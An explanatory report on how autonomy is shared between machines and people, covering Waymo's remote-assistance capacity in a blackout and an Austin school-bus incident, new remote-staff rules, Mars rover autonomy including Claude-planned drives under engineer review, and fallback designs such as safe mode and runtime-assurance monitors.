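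Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how many requests its staff can handle. The company hasn't published how long a request takes, but if each takes 30 seconds, one agent can handle two a minute and 70 agents can handle 140. Spread over 3,000 cars, this allows one request per car about every 21 minutes. The estimate is generous because the 70 include an emergency team with other duties.

Staff working at this rate all week could answer about 1.4 million requests, or 3.5 for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, which looks like more than enough on average.

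If every car instead needs help after 10 minutes of driving, the fleet at first sends 300 requests a minute and the backlog grows by 160 a minute. The growth slows because waiting cars send no new requests. The backlog levels off when about 1,600 cars, more than half the fleet, are standing still, and each waits about 11 minutes for an answer.

| Driving time between a car's requests | Requests per minute at first | Cars standing still in the long run | Time to get an answer |
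|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 50 | 25 | 30 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 100 | 50 | 30 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 150 | 200 | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 1,600 | 11 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 2,300 | 16 minutes |

The number of stranded cars rises abruptly once demand exceeds what the staff can handle. If each car requests help every 10 minutes instead of every 20, demand doubles but eight times as many cars are stranded. Waymo's fleet has also grown to more than 4,000 cars, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. The same 70 agents could keep up with that fleet only if each car requested help no more than once every 29 minutes.

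If cars needed help independently of one another, a large fleet would be easy to staff because the total number of requests would stay close to its average. With an average of 100 requests a minute, chance alone would very rarely push the number above 140.

In a blackout, however, every car in the area can need help at the same time. If all 829 cars in San Francisco's blackout area had been there at once and each had requested help every five minutes, they would have sent 166 requests a minute. That is more than all 70 agents worldwide could answer, even if no cars in other cities needed help.

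Stopped cars can also cause further delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis in images of the blackout were blocking others. He suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could compound delays beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. For instance, if agents answer requests strictly in order of arrival, they may help a car at the back of a jam while the one at the front is still waiting.

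A company can respond by adding staff, reducing the number of questions or taking cars off the road. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wants Waymo to be able to bring in a much larger workforce in an emergency. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs in the Benavides case, argues that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra staff would have to be trained and available at short notice, which is expensive for an event that may happen once a year. They also couldn't help if an earthquake cut the cars' network connection.

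Taking cars off the road early is probably more dependable than relying on remote staff. Waymo had already reduced its fleet when heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026, and it paused the service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere in the city.

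### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote staff need to give correct answers as well as prompt ones. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation, but an empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction passed the bus.

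The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed while it waited for a reply. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. A vehicle behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

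The human agent's answer determined what happened, even though the agent formally only confirmed a fact and the car kept full control of its driving. The car had correctly stopped, and it moved because the agent told it that the reason for stopping did not exist. Waymo says its cars can reject advice, but that offers limited protection here because cars request help when they are unsure, which is when they have the least basis for overruling the answer.

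If the agent had wrongly answered "Yes" about an ordinary bus, the car would have lost a little time, but a wrong "No" could have killed a child. It would therefore be reasonable to require a second agent's agreement before a car passes a vehicle that might be a loading school bus. This would take more staff time, but such questions are probably rare enough to make it practical.

The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published these preliminary findings in March 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and noted that the board's recommendations are not binding. The NTSB has since begun investigating another incident, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November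 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations that continued after a recall, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports.

### Senator Markey's investigation

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office compared their answers in a report the next month. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

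The companies gave very different figures for signal delay, and some gave none.

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to person, 80 from person to car |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figures |

Markey's office concludes that each company is setting its own safety threshold, and acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. For a company whose staff only give advice, a delay of a tenth of a second is minor compared with the time a person needs to answer and trivial compared with the waits during the blackout. The lack of a figure for Tesla is more worrying because its staff can drive the car.

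The companies replied that their cars would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, said its robotaxi would ignore guidance that "conflicts with reality", such as advice from a staff member who had seen outdated images. Markey's office cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt these assurances.

Several companies also said that a car will often seek a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if it cannot reach remote staff in time. In San Francisco, some cars waited at the junction instead. Smith writes that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

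Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office objected that traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo's spokesperson replied that the company trains all agents for the regions they support. It also leaves more complex work, such as coordinating with emergency crews, to a team based entirely in the United States.

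An agent's record of correct answers would be better evidence of competence than the country that issued the agent's driving licence. The concern about foreign licences is reasonable, since drivers in many countries never have to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. But a company can teach this rule, and the agent who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was in Michigan.

The most serious gap is that companies have not disclosed how often their remote staff intervene. By the estimate above, Waymo's staff would have plenty of spare capacity if each car needed help once an hour, but none if each needed it every 20 minutes. Regulators cannot tell how close a company is to its limit without knowing this rate and how sharply it rises in an emergency. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight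 of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### Rules for remote staff since the blackout

On 28 April 2026, California adopted the most detailed rules for remote staff. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* separates remote assistants from remote drivers. A remote driver needs a state permit, a licence held for at least three years and a good driving record. A remote assistant needs a valid licence, plus training and certification for each type of request. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* applies the same requirements to commercial robotaxis as to test vehicles.

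California's Department of Motor Vehicles has confirmed that a foreign driving licence counts as valid, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo can therefore keep its remote staff in the Philippines.

Companies must explain to the department how they decide how many assistants to have available, but this part of the rules sets no minimum number. Their safety case must include the average and maximum delay between car and assistant, and the tests they ran to show that operations can tolerate that delay. Since 1 July 2026, they have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. When officials close an area, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

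Companies must now report immobilised cars too, including whether several stopped at the same time. But the department counts a car as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. More than 96% of the long stops in the blackout would not count, because the cars eventually drove on. The Public Utilities Commission's separate measure includes them because it counts stops of two minutes or more.

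The federal BUILD America 250 Act would require remote assistants and remote drivers for driverless commercial vehicles to work in the United States. They would also need a licence to operate a commercial vehicle (Sidley, *The BUILD America 250 Act*, 2026). A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 (Hoodline, *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash*, 2026). In July 2026 Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco area, introduced a separate bill to set national standards for keeping driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

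A proposal in Washington, DC, addresses staffing numbers more directly. Its November version would let the city set a ratio of remote operators to cars and limit the operators' working hours (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). A ratio is easy to check, but one based on ordinary days would leave too few operators in a blackout. The city could instead base the ratio on a severe emergency, or require companies to withdraw cars as soon as waiting times exceed a set limit.

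## How is autonomy adjusted in space missions?

A Waymo car's query reaches remote staff in a fraction of a second, but a radio signal between Earth and Mars takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes each way, depending on the planets' positions, according to Buntz (2026) in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*. Contact is also intermittent. NASA's Deep Space Network, a set of large antennas on Earth, sends a driving plan to one of several spacecraft orbiting Mars, which relays it to the rover, according to ScienceAlert's *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control For Two Days*.

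The team on Earth therefore sends a plan for one or more sols (Martian days) and learns later what happened. Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed in February 2021, averages about 93 metres an hour when navigating by itself. If it sent a question to Earth and kept driving, it would cover 62 metres before the reply arrived, assuming a 40-minute round trip and an instant answer. A rover can get stuck within that distance. An earlier one, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

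### Permission in advance

Since nobody on Earth can take over quickly, people decide beforehand what the rover may do alone. They give it goals, limits and permissions. For a drive, the goal may be a spot beside an interesting rock. The limits include a maximum tilt, a maximum wheel slip and areas the rover must not enter. The permissions determine whether it may steer around an obstacle or must stop. When the rover reaches a limit, it usually stops and waits for a new plan. These settings work much like an autonomy profile that people fill in again before sending each plan.

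| Decision on Perseverance | Who or what makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Where to go and what to study | Scientists and engineers | Before sending the plan |
| Waypoints along the route | Rover planners, the mission's human drivers | Before sending the plan |
| Path between waypoints | AutoNav, the navigation software | During the drive |
| When to start activities, heat parts and sleep | On Board Planner, the scheduling software | Throughout the sol |
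| Whether to stop for too much slip or tilt | Fault protection, using limits from Earth | Immediately |

The division of work between people and spacecraft also changes with the phase of the mission. Perseverance landed on Mars without human intervention. Its descent took about seven minutes, and a signal took about 11 minutes to reach Earth that day, so the rover was on the ground before anyone could learn that the descent had begun.

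The Perseverance team reduced the rover's autonomy around solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact. From 8 November to 1 December 2023, the rover went back to a fixed list of commands instead of using the new scheduling software, according to *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024). Perseverance was parked, so flexible scheduling had little to offer even without radio contact, and the familiar method was presumably safer.

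### Remote Agent in 1999

In May 1999, NASA tested Remote Agent in space. It was one of the two control systems that Dorais and colleagues proposed for Mars. The software controlled Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology such as an ion engine. Remote Agent received goals, such as running the engine for certain periods and photographing asteroids for navigation, instead of a timed list of commands.

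Remote Agent had three parts. A planner turned the goals into a schedule that respected the probe's power and other limits. An executive broke each scheduled activity down into commands and issued them. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to infer which components were working, and it proposed a workaround for any fault. If the workaround made the schedule impossible, the executive requested a new schedule from the planner.

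The team planned to grant control in stages, first in a short, simple scenario and then in a longer one with onboard planning and use of the ion engine. Delays before the flight forced the team to compress this programme. The probe's ordinary flight software stayed on board throughout, and controllers could end the experiment from the ground.

Remote Agent took control on 17 May. The next day it failed to switch off the ion engine when its plan required, and the controllers ended the run. The cause was a timing error in the executive, which ran several tasks at once. One task checked for a change, found none, and prepared to wait for a signal. The signal arrived between the check and the wait, so the task missed it. Two tasks then waited for each other indefinitely (deadlock).

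This error depended on such an unlikely coincidence that it had never appeared in ground tests. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had used a model checker, a tool that systematically searches the possible orders of events, to find the same type of error in another part of the executive. The developers fixed that error, but the same pattern occurred elsewhere.

The team designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives, and Remote Agent completed it on 21 May. It handled several simulated faults correctly. When a thruster appeared to be stuck shut, for example, it switched to a way of controlling the probe's orientation without it. Livingstone could diagnose the spacecraft's hardware, but it had no model of the executive's software. People had to resolve the deadlock, and they had time because the probe was cruising through empty space with the older software in reserve.

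### How Perseverance drives

Rover planners set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. AutoNav takes images of the ground as the rover moves, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and plots a course, as Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* explains. Its images show the terrain only from the rover's position, so it cannot plan far ahead.

The planners also choose how much freedom AutoNav has. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the distance Perseverance had driven in each mode by December 2025.

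| Mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth | 23.4% |
| Guarded | Checks the terrain and stops at an obstacle | 0.6% |
| Avoid all | Steers around obstacles and forbidden areas | 75.3% |

Maimone and colleagues also write that Perseverance has done over 90% of its driving autonomously, a figure that Universe Today repeats. The breakdown does not support this figure if "autonomously" means that the rover chose its own path. The 90% figure may include drives on which the rover analysed the terrain but followed a path sent from Earth. On its longest drive, on 19 June 2025, Perseverance covered 411.7 metres and chose its own path for 403 of them.

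Engineers initially set cautious limits on AutoNav. It was not allowed to climb slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on a test rover's performance in pure sand. This was enough for nearly all driving on the crater floor. But from 20 March to 24 May 2024, the ground was so steep or rocky that the rover could not use AutoNav at all. The team ran thousands of simulations and eventually raised the tilt limit to 24 degrees (Verma, 2026, *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*). The team also let the rover pass over terrain with less clearance under its body. The old limits had prevented AutoNav from using abilities it probably already had.

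A software update for the Perseverance rover in August 2025 contained 14 changes related to driving. The team could not test them all in time because engineers had removed some of the wheel motors from the rover's twin on Earth for endurance tests. The team installed the update but kept new features switched off until they passed their tests. A few changes could not be switched off, so the team tested those before installation.

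People can also relax a limit for a single drive. Perseverance uses visual odometry, which measures the rover's movement by tracking visible features from one image to the next. If the wheels turn but the view hardly changes, the rover is slipping. The method had a success rate of 99.83%, but late in 2024 the rover reached a 75-metre stretch so featureless that visual odometry failed 34 times, and fault protection ended two drives early.

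For the third attempt, planners disabled the usual response to these failures and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They chose this distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned through 20 metres without moving it forward. They also knew from the previous drives that the ground was firm. Fault protection could not adjust for this because it applied the same rule on all terrain.

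The further a rover drives without help, the less certain it becomes of its position. People usually correct this by finding the rover on a map made from orbit, which takes at least one exchange of signals with Earth. On 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre autonomous drive, Perseverance did this by itself for the first time. It compared five pairs of images with a stored map and updated its position.

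The processor that did this originally supported the mission's helicopter. It has no protection against radiation, which had damaged some of its memory, so the software repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On the first use, one attempt failed a memory check and the next two gave identical answers. Repeating the calculation protects against random memory errors, but it would not catch a mistake in the map or the method, because that would affect both results equally.

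### Rescheduling the day

Under the old method, a plan specified when each activity would start and when the rover would wake, sleep and heat its motors. Operators had to predict how long everything would take, and they added generous margins. On Curiosity, an older Mars rover, activities took 28% less time on average than predicted, according to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020). When an activity finished early, the rover sat idle until the next fixed start time. On Perseverance, idle time wastes energy because just being awake drains the battery.

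On 5 October 2023, Perseverance began using the On Board Planner. Operators still list the activities, up to 100 in a plan, and give each one a priority, a time window and any conditions it depends on. They also set limits such as a minimum battery charge. The planner sets the start time of each activity and adds the heating, waking and sleeping they need, but it cannot add new scientific tasks.

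The scheduling part of the software takes the activities in order of priority, puts each into a slot that satisfies all the limits, and never moves an activity it has already placed. This method can miss the best schedule, but it requires little computing. Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 megahertz, far slower than a phone's, and the planner shares it with other software.

A second part carries out the schedule and adjusts it. If a drive ends 20 minutes early, this part can start the next observation sooner, if the instrument is warm enough, and the rover can go to sleep earlier. If the drive runs late, it postpones the observation. If the delay is too long, it removes the observation so the scheduler can search for another slot.

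The software also builds a new schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, or when one ends much earlier or later than expected. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports an average of 16 revisions a day.

Conditions between activities prevent these changes from producing a senseless schedule, such as one that takes a post-drive picture before the drive. They can also limit the effects of a failure. In one test, engineers made activity A fail. Activity C required A to succeed, so the planner dropped C. Activity D required only that C had finished or was not on the schedule, so D still went ahead. With a stricter condition, a single failure could have cancelled the rest of the day's activities.

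### How the planner earned its place

Development began in 2016, but the main test campaign started only in October 2021, after Perseverance had landed. By then the engineers had hundreds of real plans to convert into the new format and run in simulation. They also varied the simulated temperatures, made activities run late and deliberately introduced failures. Parjan and Gaines report that the first release met 154 requirements and that the team resolved 57 anomalies. Several of the most serious anomalies involved heating, because the planner had to warm a part at the right time even if the rover slept in the meantime.

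Some anomalies led to a software correction and others to a new rule for operators. Adding a rule is quicker, but it leaves the fault in place and relies on operators to avoid it.

Chien (2025), in an earlier talk titled *Trusted AI on Mars*, describes how the team introduced the planner:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | Full trials on the twin rover on Earth |
| February to May 2023 | Weekly walkthroughs with scientists |
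| May to July 2023 | Three brief uses on Mars to demonstrate basic functions |
| August 2023 | Final rehearsal on the twin rover |
| 5 October 2023 | Regular use on Mars |

More than 150 staff completed a training course of over ten hours before regular use began. The planner's authority also grew in steps. The first release could save energy for later sols, and the second could use it for extra activities the same day.

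The designers also gave up some performance to keep the software easy to check. They had developed a way to predict how long each rescheduling would take, which would have allowed a tighter schedule, but decided the benefit did not justify the extra complexity and testing.

By September 2025, the planner had controlled 656 sols. Chien reports very few anomalies, none of which caused a return to the old method. This good record is partly due to the narrow scope of the planner's decisions. A badly timed observation usually wastes an hour or some energy. Decisions about heating and battery charge could do more damage, but they are constrained by operators' limits and separate fault protection.

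### How much more science?

*The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the software has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%.

Chien's 2025 talk gave a narrower measure, based on activities that operators mark as optional, to be done only if there is energy to spare. Over more than 300 sols, the rover completed 96% of these, which added about 7.7% to its other activities. The figure comes from an informal analysis by the planner's developers. The rover also needs fewer sols just to recharge and so finishes its main work sooner, an effect that Chien considers more valuable but that the figure doesn't include.

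Both gains are well below 28%, which is how much less time Curiosity's activities took than predicted. This is unsurprising because saving time does not help if the next activity has to wait for daylight, for instance, and a full battery cannot store more energy. In the planner's first months, about 20% of the energy it saved was wasted because the battery was already full. No second rover explored the same ground with the old method, so any estimate of the benefit depends on assumptions about what Perseverance would otherwise have done. The evidence for a moderate gain is still fairly strong, because engineers can compare the planned and actual durations of thousands of activities.

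### Two drives with waypoints from Claude

In December 2025, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the Perseverance rover for NASA, tried automating a decision that people on Earth had always made. For two drives, Claude, a family of AI models from Anthropic, chose the rover's waypoints. It used high-resolution images from orbit and data on the slope of the terrain, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

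Engineers gave Claude information from their years of driving rovers, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Claude identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a route, and criticised and revised its own work. It then wrote the commands in the language rover planners use.

The engineers ran these commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted position along the route. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor more clearly than orbital images did, so the planners divided the route there more finely.

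Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, with AutoNav steering around obstacles between the waypoints as usual. Engineers decided where the rover should go, corrected the route and approved the commands, so ScienceAlert's description of the rover as driving "without human control" is misleading. JPL's statement that the AI created the route without input from human route planners also omits the corrections that Anthropic reports.

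The planning software on Earth went from supporting the planners to proposing a whole route for their approval. The rover's own level of autonomy stayed the same, because it still received waypoints from Earth. Signal delay was not a problem because the planners approved the route before it was sent.

The engineers estimate that the method will halve the time it takes to plan a route. Two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude would propose a dangerous route, or how reliably reviewers would notice. If most routes need only minor changes, reviewers may also start checking them less carefully, an effect known as automation complacency. In October 2026, Verma said the team was still exploring generative AI for route planning.

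### A faster rover in the desert

Longer drives will leave even more decisions to the rover. In March 2026, JPL engineers tested a prototype called ERNEST in the Colorado Desert of southern California. It covered 26 kilometres in 37 hours of driving over seven days, according to JPL's *NASA Testing Advanced Capabilities for Moon, Mars Rovers* (2026). It averaged about 0.7 kilometres an hour, more than seven times Perseverance's average with AutoNav. The team also drove it at dawn, dusk and night to imitate the long shadows near the Moon's poles.

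ERNEST is 1.2 metres long and can lift each of its four wheels to climb over obstacles. It learned when to do this through reinforcement learning in a simulator, where it could practise for thousands of hours over a weekend. Engineers then watched it drive itself over sand ripples, rubble and steps on a test course. They have not yet combined this skill with long-range navigation, so the rover cannot compare climbing over an obstacle with taking a longer way round.

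JPL says the engineers, who were walking behind the rover in the desert, intervened minimally, but it does not say how many times. On Mars, a problem that a person could fix in a minute might delay the rover by a sol or end the mission, so the number and type of interventions would be more informative than the distance driven.

### With a crew aboard

Astronauts beside a machine can see it, touch it and respond within seconds, which makes it practical for the machine to request help in the middle of a task. On Mars, a crew member could steer a rover through a difficult passage that a team on Earth would have to plan a day ahead. People on Earth can also help machines on the Moon more directly than those on Mars, because a signal takes less than three seconds to get there and back.

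The crew's safety also depends on many of these machines, and the crew's time is limited. In one life-support scenario from Dorais and colleagues, an astronaut replaces a wick in the water-recycling system while the control software keeps running and warns of mistakes, such as leaving the evaporator on. In another, a circuit in a power plant fails, and the software immediately routes power around it and narrows down the fault. The crew repairs it the next day and spends less time outside because of the diagnosis. Dorais and colleagues also want the software to limit what people can do by accident, so that a crew member who takes control of a rover cannot overturn it or drain its batteries.

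Software can also plan around the crew's needs. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a planner that schedules a spacecraft's electrical equipment over the next two hours, keeping peak demand and total energy within limits. Another planner added tests to the schedule of a single instrument two to three weeks ahead. Both planners had far fewer choices than a rover's planner.

For most other work, astronauts follow written procedures. On the International Space Station, they traditionally carried out every step of these by hand. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, developed a way to automate them gradually. Each step can have one of three settings:

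- With the manual setting, a person performs the step and tells the software when it is complete.
- With the consent setting, the software asks for approval and then performs the step.
- With the automatic setting, the software performs the step as soon as the necessary conditions hold.

Procedure writers decide which autonomy settings each step allows. Some steps must stay manual because the station has no sensor to confirm the result, and others because the flight rules require human approval. Within these limits, the crew can change a setting just before running the procedure. Because the procedure already contains both manual and automatic versions, NASA does not have to certify it again after each change.

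Schreckenghost and colleagues tried this on a detailed simulation of the station's power system. They made a switch trip unexpectedly, which cut power to everything connected behind it. The procedure for this fault is to look for the cause and close the switch again if it is safe. They ran the procedure once with every step manual and once with some steps automatic, without rewriting it in between. The trial showed that the settings worked, but it did not measure whether astronauts became faster or made fewer mistakes.

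Writing the automatic versions also showed that the manual procedures often left out the conditions that had to hold before a step, because astronauts learned them in training. An automatic step needs these conditions in writing, which can also help a person doing the step by hand. One weakness of the design is that the software stops the whole procedure if someone refuses consent to a step. A crew member dealing with a power failure might prefer to do that step by hand and continue.

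In this system only people can change the settings, whereas Dorais and colleagues also allowed the machine to do so. This restriction suits a crew that is still learning to trust the software, but it would work less well in an emergency when everyone is asleep.

NASA also gives crews authority over the spacecraft itself. Under its human-rating requirements, which a vehicle must meet before it carries astronauts, the crew must be able to override automatic control, including an automatic abort. The exception is when switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. The crew must also be able to steer the spacecraft by hand, except during parts of the climb through Earth's atmosphere, when a small steering error can overload the structure and a person may be too slow to correct it.

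These exceptions exist for the same reason as the emergency manoeuvre in a Level 3 car. The rules also require the spacecraft to perform its vital functions without help from the ground, so a crew that loses contact with Earth still has working automation.

Orion, NASA's capsule for flights to the Moon, normally flies itself, but it has hand controllers for the crew. The plan for Artemis II, its first mission with astronauts, included a piloting test in Earth orbit soon after launch. The crew was to turn Orion around and fly it by hand near the rocket's spent upper stage, to judge how it handled before later missions had to dock with another vehicle. Computers will normally perform those dockings, so astronauts will have few other chances in flight to practise for when they have to take over.

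## What should happen when nobody takes over?

The person who should take over may be asleep, busy or out of radio contact. The machine then needs a fallback, a response it can carry out alone that leaves it able to wait for help. A car usually stops somewhere, and a spacecraft usually enters safe mode. Both responses can cause harm. A Cruise robotaxi worsened a pedestrian's injuries while pulling over, and the Japanese satellite Hitomi broke apart after it entered its version of safe mode.

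### Where a car can stop

A minimal risk manoeuvre brings a car to its minimal risk condition, and an unanswered transition demand is only one reason to start it. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons, including a failed sensor, a lost radio connection, flash ice and events the designers never considered. The best manoeuvre depends on what still works in the car and what is around it.

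| Option | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced ability, for example slowly to the next exit | Steering, brakes and enough sensors still work | The fault gets worse while the car is moving |
| Stop in the lane | The fault is severe, or there is nowhere else to go | Another vehicle hits the car from behind |
| Reach a shoulder or parking area first | The car can still change lanes safely | The car hits something it failed to detect on the way |

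Stopping in a motorway lane is particularly dangerous because the traffic behind approaches fast. On a town street, drivers go more slowly and are more used to stationary cars.

A minimal risk condition is therefore only the least risky state that the car can reach at the time, and it may not be safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) likewise does not count a stop as a safe state if it carries more than the accepted risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest limiting the operational design domain to places where the car could also stop with acceptable risk. For example, a car might drive well through a long tunnel without a shoulder but have nowhere safe to stop if a sensor failed halfway. Under this rule, it would have to avoid the tunnel.

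European Union rules let a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. A 2024 ISO standard always requires a person to be involved. But Kröger and Brettin found no rules on what to do with a car whose fault remains. A remote operator may have to choose between leaving the car in a dangerous place and moving it with a defect that could make it swerve.

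Kröger and Brettin worked through five causes with up to eight experts, tracing what could happen after each. In most cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside its design limits. The exercise relied on expert judgement, so it identifies possible problems but not how common they are.

### Spacecraft fault protection and safe mode

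Fault protection is the set of monitors and automatic responses that deal with failures on a spacecraft. A minor fault may only require a switch to a spare component. Safe mode is the last barrier, according to Spaceflight101's *Japanese Hitomi X-Ray Observatory declared Lost, Post-Mortem Investigation begins*. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the Japanese space agency's investigation, describes how the satellite's safe mode was supposed to work:

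1. The satellite switches to its spare control computer, gyroscope, Sun sensor and thrusters.
2. It fires the thrusters to slow any rotation faster than 0.08 degrees per second.
3. It looks for the Sun, turning around each axis in turn if necessary.
4. It points its solar panels at the Sun, rotates slowly to save fuel and waits for commands.

This works in orbit because the satellite can wait there for days. A probe arriving at another planet has only one chance to fire its engine for long enough that the planet's gravity can capture it. If a minor fault triggers safe mode and shuts down the engine, the probe flies past the planet and the mission is lost, even though the probe still works. A lander has even less time before it hits the ground, and pointing its solar panels at the Sun does not slow its descent.

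Mission designers may therefore disable safe mode during orbit insertion or landing. Fault protection then tries to keep the manoeuvre going. For example, it may switch to a spare computer and resume the engine burn, while ignoring faults that can wait an hour. A serious fault may go uncorrected while safe mode is off, so it makes sense to keep this period short and restore safe mode immediately afterwards.

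Hitomi's designers also tried to avoid unnecessary switches to safe mode because each one would have reduced observing time. This reason is weaker than the risk of a probe missing its only chance to arrive, since astronomers can usually repeat a missed observation.

### Runtime assurance

A fallback also has to start in time. Runtime assurance uses a monitor to switch from a complex controller to a simpler, verified one before the vehicle becomes unsafe. This is particularly useful for neural networks, which engineers can rarely verify completely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that no amount of design, testing and verification can guarantee that a learning-enabled system will meet only the situations its developers anticipated.

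The most common design is the Simplex architecture, which Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe. It has three components and a rule that connects them:

- The main controller performs well but comes with no guarantee of safety.
- The backup controller is simple enough to analyse, and may do no more than stop the machine.
- The monitor repeatedly checks the state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
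- The switching rule determines when the backup takes control and when the main controller gets it back.

The rule depends on the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup can still keep the machine safe. Let S be the set of states that do not break a safety limit, and let E be a small set of stable states, such as standing still. The recoverable set R is then:

R = { x : if the backup takes over in state x, the machine stays in S from then on and settles in E }

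This has to hold for all the conditions the machine may meet, including different road surfaces. R is smaller than S. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second, 20 metres from a wall, is still in S because it has not hit anything, but it is outside R because its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. A monitor that only checked whether the car was touching something, or was about to, would switch too late.

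Most monitors check for collisions and for leaving the road, but a delivery robot can avoid every collision and still run out of battery and get stranded. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead checks whether a command would still allow the vehicle to complete its trip, for example without entering a forbidden area or using up its remaining budget.

### A braking example

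Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller brakes in a straight line at 6 metres per second squared, and it takes 0.5 seconds from the monitor's decision until the brakes work fully. With speed v, delay t and braking a, the car needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 30 × 0.5 + 30²/(2 × 6) = 15 + 75 = 90 metres

If the monitor switches at 90 metres, the car stops just as it touches the obstacle. The monitor must therefore switch earlier, by a margin that depends on the errors it might make. The errors in this table are invented but plausible.

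| Possible error | Stopping distance to allow |
|---|---|
| None | 90 m |
| The monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds | 93 m |
| The obstacle is 5 metres closer than measured | 95 m |
| The car is moving 1 metre per second faster than measured | 96 m |
| The brakes achieve only 5 metres per second squared | 105 m |
| All of these at once | 120 m |

The brakes matter most here, so estimating how slippery the road is may help more than a better distance sensor. If the sensors can reliably detect obstacles only up to 100 metres away, the car has to slow to about 27 metres per second to keep the full margin.

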